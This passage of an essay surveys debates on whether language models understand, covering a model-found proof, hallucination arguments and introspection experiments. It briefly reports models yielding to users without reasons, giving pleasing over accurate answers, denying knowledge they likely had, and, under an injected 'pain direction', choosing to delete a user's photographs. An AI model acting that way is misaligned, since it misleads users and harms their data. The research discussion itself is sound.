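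The proof is less complete as evidence of the abilities that Woodward and Hills describe. Someone who understands it should be able to say what would change if the problem were different. For example, every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space with two or more dimensions has a nontrivial invariant subspace, so the construction must break down there. It would be easy to test whether a model can say which step fails and why, and a model that could would show more understanding than the proof does alone.

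The paper can't settle whether the model understands on a model-based account, because the proof is the model's output and not a description of its workings. The proof might have come from a few general principles or from an enormous collection of tricks that happened to combine well. Five pages is compact, but Wilkenfeld's idea of compression applies to whatever the model used to find the argument, which may not be compact.

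Some of the understanding may also belong to what Chen and colleagues call a distributed system, if the model produced thousands of attempts and a checker or a researcher picked out the one that worked. Zhang points out more broadly that people supply the problem, the theory around it and the standard of success. That is true, but most mathematicians also spend their careers on problems that other people posed. This reliance on people limits what the proof shows about the model's understanding, but it isn't a reason to deny that the model understood anything.

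Worries about grounding are also weakest in mathematics. Mathematicians can't see or touch an infinite-dimensional space either, and they learn about it largely from definitions and proofs. A requirement about causal history is therefore hard to apply here without ruling out human understanding too. The proof doesn't show whether a model meets a requirement of conscious experience, since it would read the same whether or not the model had any experience while writing it.

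### Tasks with no answer to check

Proofs are unusual because a computer can check whether they are right. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that can be checked like this and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can have a model attempt millions of problems with checkable answers and reward the right ones, but nobody can automatically mark an essay on the causes of a war or a judgement about which scientific question is worth asking.

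People who doubt that models understand can point out that understanding usually carries over to related tasks. A mathematician who can prove hard theorems can normally also tell which theorems are interesting. If a model is skilled only at tasks that can be checked automatically, it may have learned how to satisfy the checker in each field and little about the field itself. The modular addition network is some evidence against this conclusion, because it too learned only from right and wrong answers and ended up with a correct general method.

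The gap may also look larger than it is, because experts often disagree about open-ended work, which makes good work harder to recognize. A fairer comparison would stay within one subject. Researchers could ask the model that found the new operator to referee unpublished papers in the same field, some with subtle gaps in the argument, before anyone had put the papers into a form a computer could check.

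## What a hallucination shows about understanding

AI systems can now prove new theorems, but language models still invent court cases and dates of birth. Many people conclude from these fabrications that the models understand nothing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, attribute hallucinations to reliance on correlation instead of "grounded understanding", and warn that fluent answers create an illusion of understanding. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) draws a similar conclusion from models' errors and inconsistent answers on tasks that people find easy.

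### From invented facts to no understanding

The argument has four steps:

1. Language models state falsehoods about a subject as fluently as they state truths.
2. Anyone who understood the subject would not do this.
3. So the models do not understand the subject.
4. The same process produces their true statements, so they do not understand those either.

The first step is roughly true, although models differ a great deal in how often they answer questions they should decline. In the second, a failure counts as proof that a capacity is missing. But performance doesn't always reflect competence, as Millière and Buckner point out. Cappelen and Dever warn against the "Performance-Existence Fallacy", which is inferring from poor performance that a capacity doesn't exist.

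People who understand a subject also make things up. In classic experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, described by van Duijn and colleagues, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. People can even fail to notice when someone swaps what they chose for something else, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a later version of this experiment that used a brain-computer interface. Misleading feedback influenced people's reports most when their own internal evidence was weak, and they could be very confident in wrong reports. This is rather like a model inventing someone's birthday when its training text barely mentions the real one, yet nobody would conclude that these people understood nothing.

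Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has used this comparison against Gary Marcus, who thinks that language models have a limited understanding of language. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus quotes Hinton as saying that hallucinations are "exactly what people do". The comparison refutes the second step of the argument, but it isn't evidence that models understand, since a program that strings words together at random also produces falsehoods.

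Critics may also hold models to a higher standard than people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Linguists have often ignored people's slips when describing what speakers know about grammar, so expecting near-perfect scores from a model is inconsistent. Linguists could treat people and models alike by either discounting slips or counting them under matched conditions.

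The fourth step holds only if a model understands either everything it produces or none of it. But a student who guesses the year of a treaty may still be able to explain why the war began. Merullo and colleagues' experiment suggests that factual recall and reasoning can fail separately in models too.

### Errors that count against understanding

A single wrong date is very weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, because no amount of understanding would let it work out an arbitrary fact such as Kalai's birthday. Repeating a popular myth from its training text isn't much stronger evidence, because well-informed people repeat myths too.

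Incoherence is more serious. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* reports that simply switching the order of items in a question can produce a different and sometimes wildly wrong answer. Sceptics take this brittleness as a sign that a model depends on how familiar a task looks and hasn't grasped its structure. Inconsistent answers damage the case for understanding when the model has the information it needs, which DeepSeek-V3 probably lacked when it gave three different birthdays. If a model says that iron expands when heated but predicts that an iron rail will get shorter on a hot day, it has probably learned two sentences without learning how heat affects length.

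How often a model fails across close variants of a question also matters. Isolated failures, like most of those in Kelly and colleagues' test, look more like lapses than a lack of understanding.

A failure to respond to correction can also count against understanding. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, argues that a human student fits each mistake into a broader understanding of the subject, while a model's corrections are more like adjusting the parameters of a formula. That is a fair description of training, but it doesn't cover what a trained model does with a correction during a conversation. Suppose a model has said that Kalai was born on 3 July and that his star sign is Cancer, and a user replies that he was born in autumn. A model that understands how the claims are connected should withdraw both. If it changes the date but keeps the star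 sign, it has replaced a phrase without working out what else the correction affects.

Giving in too easily is also a fault. A model that abandons 7 × 8 = 56 because a user objects without giving a reason is responding to pressure, not evidence. It may still understand multiplication, since training that rewards pleasing answers could produce the same behaviour. Researchers could check by asking again in new conversations. If the model consistently answers 56 and uses it correctly in longer problems, such training probably explains why it gave in.

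### Whether a mistake requires content

Some people argue instead that hallucination implies a minimal kind of mind. To be mistaken about Kalai's birthday, a system must have some state that is about Kalai's birthday. So anyone who says a model has made an epistemic error has already accepted that the model's states have content.

The argument works if an epistemic error is a false belief or another false internal state, but not if it is an assertion that goes beyond the evidence, because then only the sentence needs to have content. In the blog essay *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea argues that people can treat a language model's sentence as a claim about Paris or a court case, and that it can succeed or fail as one, without the model meaning it as a speaker would. A sceptic can therefore say that "3 July" is false and unsupported and still deny that anything in the model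 is about Kalai.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't easily use this reply, because they argue that model outputs have no literal meaning. On their view, "Kalai was born on 3 July" is not strictly false when a model produces it. They would have to say that the falsehood is in the reader's interpretation.

Even if a hallucination involves a false internal state, being able to represent something is much less than understanding it. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, holds that understanding requires content that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself, not just for an observer. A system that understands must also be sensitive to error, responsive to reasons and able, in principle, to recognize its own mistakes. A frog that snaps at a bee has misrepresented it, but the frog may have no way to treat this as a mistake.

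Krzanowski imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws deliberately, but any meaning comes from the Egyptologists who read the result. The example shows that consciousness and purpose aren't enough for understanding. It helps less in deciding whether language models understand, because they have learned a great deal about how words relate to each other and the copier has learned nothing like that about the hieroglyphs.

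Krzanowski adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense and couldn't tell that it was nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald accept almost the same prediction but argue that models' new sentences have meaning, so the prediction doesn't help us choose between the two sides. Krzanowski also claims that models never evaluate whether an answer makes sense, based largely on their training objective. But the circuit that makes Claude decline questions about unfamiliar names is at least a crude check on whether it should answer.

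### Whether a sceptic can keep the phrase

A sceptic who wants to keep the phrase "epistemic error" can apply it to the user. Rosenbacke and colleagues analyse the conversations between the Google engineer Blake Lemoine and the chatbot LaMDA in this way. LaMDA produced sentences about being a person and fearing being turned off. Lemoine took them as reports of real feelings and promised to make sure others treated it well, and each reply then seemed to confirm the last. This analysis explains how Lemoine came to hold a belief without good grounds, but it doesn't cover a false answer that nobody believes, which is still a hallucination.

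The other option is to treat the model as a faulty instrument. A smoke alarm may stay silent during a fire because its sensor missed the smoke, or because the sensor detected it but the siren was broken. The sceptic can similarly distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that stores the fact but misreports it. But this distinction relies on internal states that come close to representations in the minimal sense. The sceptic can therefore keep the phrase and still deny that the model understands, if they give up the claim that nothing in a model represents anything.

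### The four combinations

The two disputes therefore allow four combinations of answers.

| Position | Who holds it, or comes closest | What it must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations are epistemic errors, and models understand | Cappelen and Dever | Why a system that understands so much invents details without noticing |
| Hallucinations are epistemic errors, but models do not understand | Floridi and colleagues | Why standards for knowledge apply to a system that grasps nothing |
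| Hallucinations are not epistemic errors, but models understand | People who think a capable model is simply bluffing | Why models invent so much where they lack information |
| Hallucinations are not epistemic errors, and models do not understand | Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Krzanowski | How models solve unfamiliar problems and sometimes decline questions they can't answer |

Cappelen and Dever attribute understanding, beliefs and knowledge to advanced language models, so they can treat many hallucinations as ordinary false beliefs. But they would have to call the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for the same person guesses.

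Floridi and colleagues' position is consistent because it requires only a standard for judging outputs. But under that standard, the word "error" describes a defective product more than a failed attempt to get something right.

The third position is the hardest to defend. It may be right about a model that has the correct answer but gives a more pleasing one, since that is a failure of honesty rather than knowledge. But a model that understands a subject has states about it, and some of those states could be false. It would be strange if none of the model's hallucinations came from false states.

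People who hold the fourth position can easily explain why a model invents a birthday, but they find it harder to explain how one could produce a correct proof of something nobody had proved before. If they accept the argument of *Language Without Propositions*, they also need to explain, without appealing to truth, why some models decline questions only when the answer is missing.

### Knowing the limits of a subject

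If understanding includes being able to recognize one's mistakes, it may also include knowing the limits of one's knowledge. These limits are of two kinds, and only one belongs to the subject.

Understanding a subject includes knowing what would count as evidence in it, because what counts as evidence depends on how the subject's facts are related. A person who understands how biographical facts are connected knows that nobody can work out a mathematician's birthday from their theorems, and that a birth certificate would settle it. Someone who understands chemistry knows which predictions would require an experiment.

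Knowing whether you remember a fact is different, because it depends on your memory and not on how the ideas in a subject relate to each other. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research in which people used shallow cues such as familiarity, not access to the memory itself, to judge how well they had memorized something. Similarly, a familiar name seems to stop Claude from declining a question even when it can't recall the answer.

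DeepSeek-V3's wrong birth dates for Kalai show that it failed to monitor its own information. They would count against its understanding of biography only if the model also treated the date as something it could infer, for example by explaining how Kalai's research showed that he was born in July. Even if monitoring isn't part of understanding a subject, it matters a great deal for whether people should trust a model.

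### Claims about their own experience

Models also make statements about themselves, and some are much harder to check than someone's birthday. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose. Šekrst counts this as a hallucination, following a definition that includes opinions and feelings the source material doesn't support. Šekrst argues that people could mistake such hallucinations for signs of consciousness. If a conscious AI ever existed, they could also wrongly dismiss its reports as hallucinations.

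To support the claim that humanlike answers can come from randomness, Šekrst asked OpenAI models who the last survivor of the Titanic was. At low temperature settings they correctly answered Millvina Dean. At higher ones GPT-3 gave more imaginative wrong answers, such as Violet Jessop. The test shows that raising the temperature can make a model more inventive and less accurate, but we learn little from it about experience. Šekrst also compares these models with WikiBERT, which learned mainly from Wikipedia and gave a plain factual answer about the Titanic. But WikiBERT can't generate new text, as Šekrst acknowledges, so it couldn't have invented a story whatever its training data.

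Calling a model's declaration of love a hallucination because models can't feel love assumes an answer to the question of whether they are conscious. If the declaration is a hallucination because nothing supports it, then a confident denial of feelings may be one too. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of such denials in 115 models, argues that developers train models to deny experience and preferences, and that this makes the models unreliable reporters of their own states. Neither a trained denial nor a declaration copied from romantic fiction is much evidence of what is happening inside the model.

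Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' denials of sentience are at least sincere. They asked 51 general questions about consciousness and trained classifiers to infer from a model's activations which answer it took to be true. Qwen3-32b gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.97 when the questions were about humans and 0.12 when the same questions were about itself. The best classifier gave 0.98 and 0.07. When they told the model to answer "Yes" to everything, its answers changed, but this classifier still put the model's belief in its own sentience below 0.25. It also flagged cases where the model denied having knowledge that it very likely had, for example about fraud.

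This is good evidence that the denials match something inside the model, but not that they are accurate. A model could learn from training that it isn't sentient, and represent that as true, without examining itself. Researchers can also change what a model reports without showing that the report is about anything. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) discusses an experiment that steered a model with the difference between its activations when affirming and when denying consciousness. The reports changed, which showed only that they depended on the model's tendency to give such reports.

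### Self-reports that researchers can check

Researchers can avoid this problem by creating an internal state and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns for concepts such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. It noticed the change before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words. But Lindsey warns that other details it gave, such as describing the thoughts as feeling "overly intense", may be confabulated.

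Later experiments suggest a narrower ability. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was unusual without reliably identifying it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. The models also couldn't reliably tell a change to the prompt from a change to their activations when the researchers offered both as options.

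Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is odd. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network got too large. Its reports would often be correct, but we wouldn't say the program was examining its own thoughts.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning they have information about how they would respond that an outside observer lacks. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) discusses a study of judgements about language in which a model's apparent advantage in describing itself came largely from similarity between models. Van Duijn and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed.

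A language model can contain information that it fails to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked which it was. Early in pretraining, a probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right only 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But when the researchers altered a later layer instead, the finished model scored only 37.7%, so its success with the earlier layer is weak evidence that it can inspect itself in general.

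In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a "pain direction" into language models. This is a pattern of activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states, and it need not involve any feeling. Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials, although probes on the models tested could distinguish it from sadness at least 98% of the time. The pattern also affected the model's choices. When choosing between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction and 16–29% with the sadness direction.

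Trained denial doesn't fully explain the lack of pain reports. Ferrara also tested versions of the Qwen models that other researchers had trained to stop denying feelings, and they still almost never named the pain. At a high dose, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of neutral passages written by someone else, so the pattern probably affected everything it wrote.

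Ferrara then trained the models to report the injected states, and they did so correctly on all 40 tasks held back from training. A self-report can therefore depend on an internal state even if models don't normally report it. But in a separate test with states left out of the training, Llama named none of them correctly and Qwen2.5-7B named at most 6%. The models often reported that nothing had changed, or gave the new state the name of a similar one they had learned.
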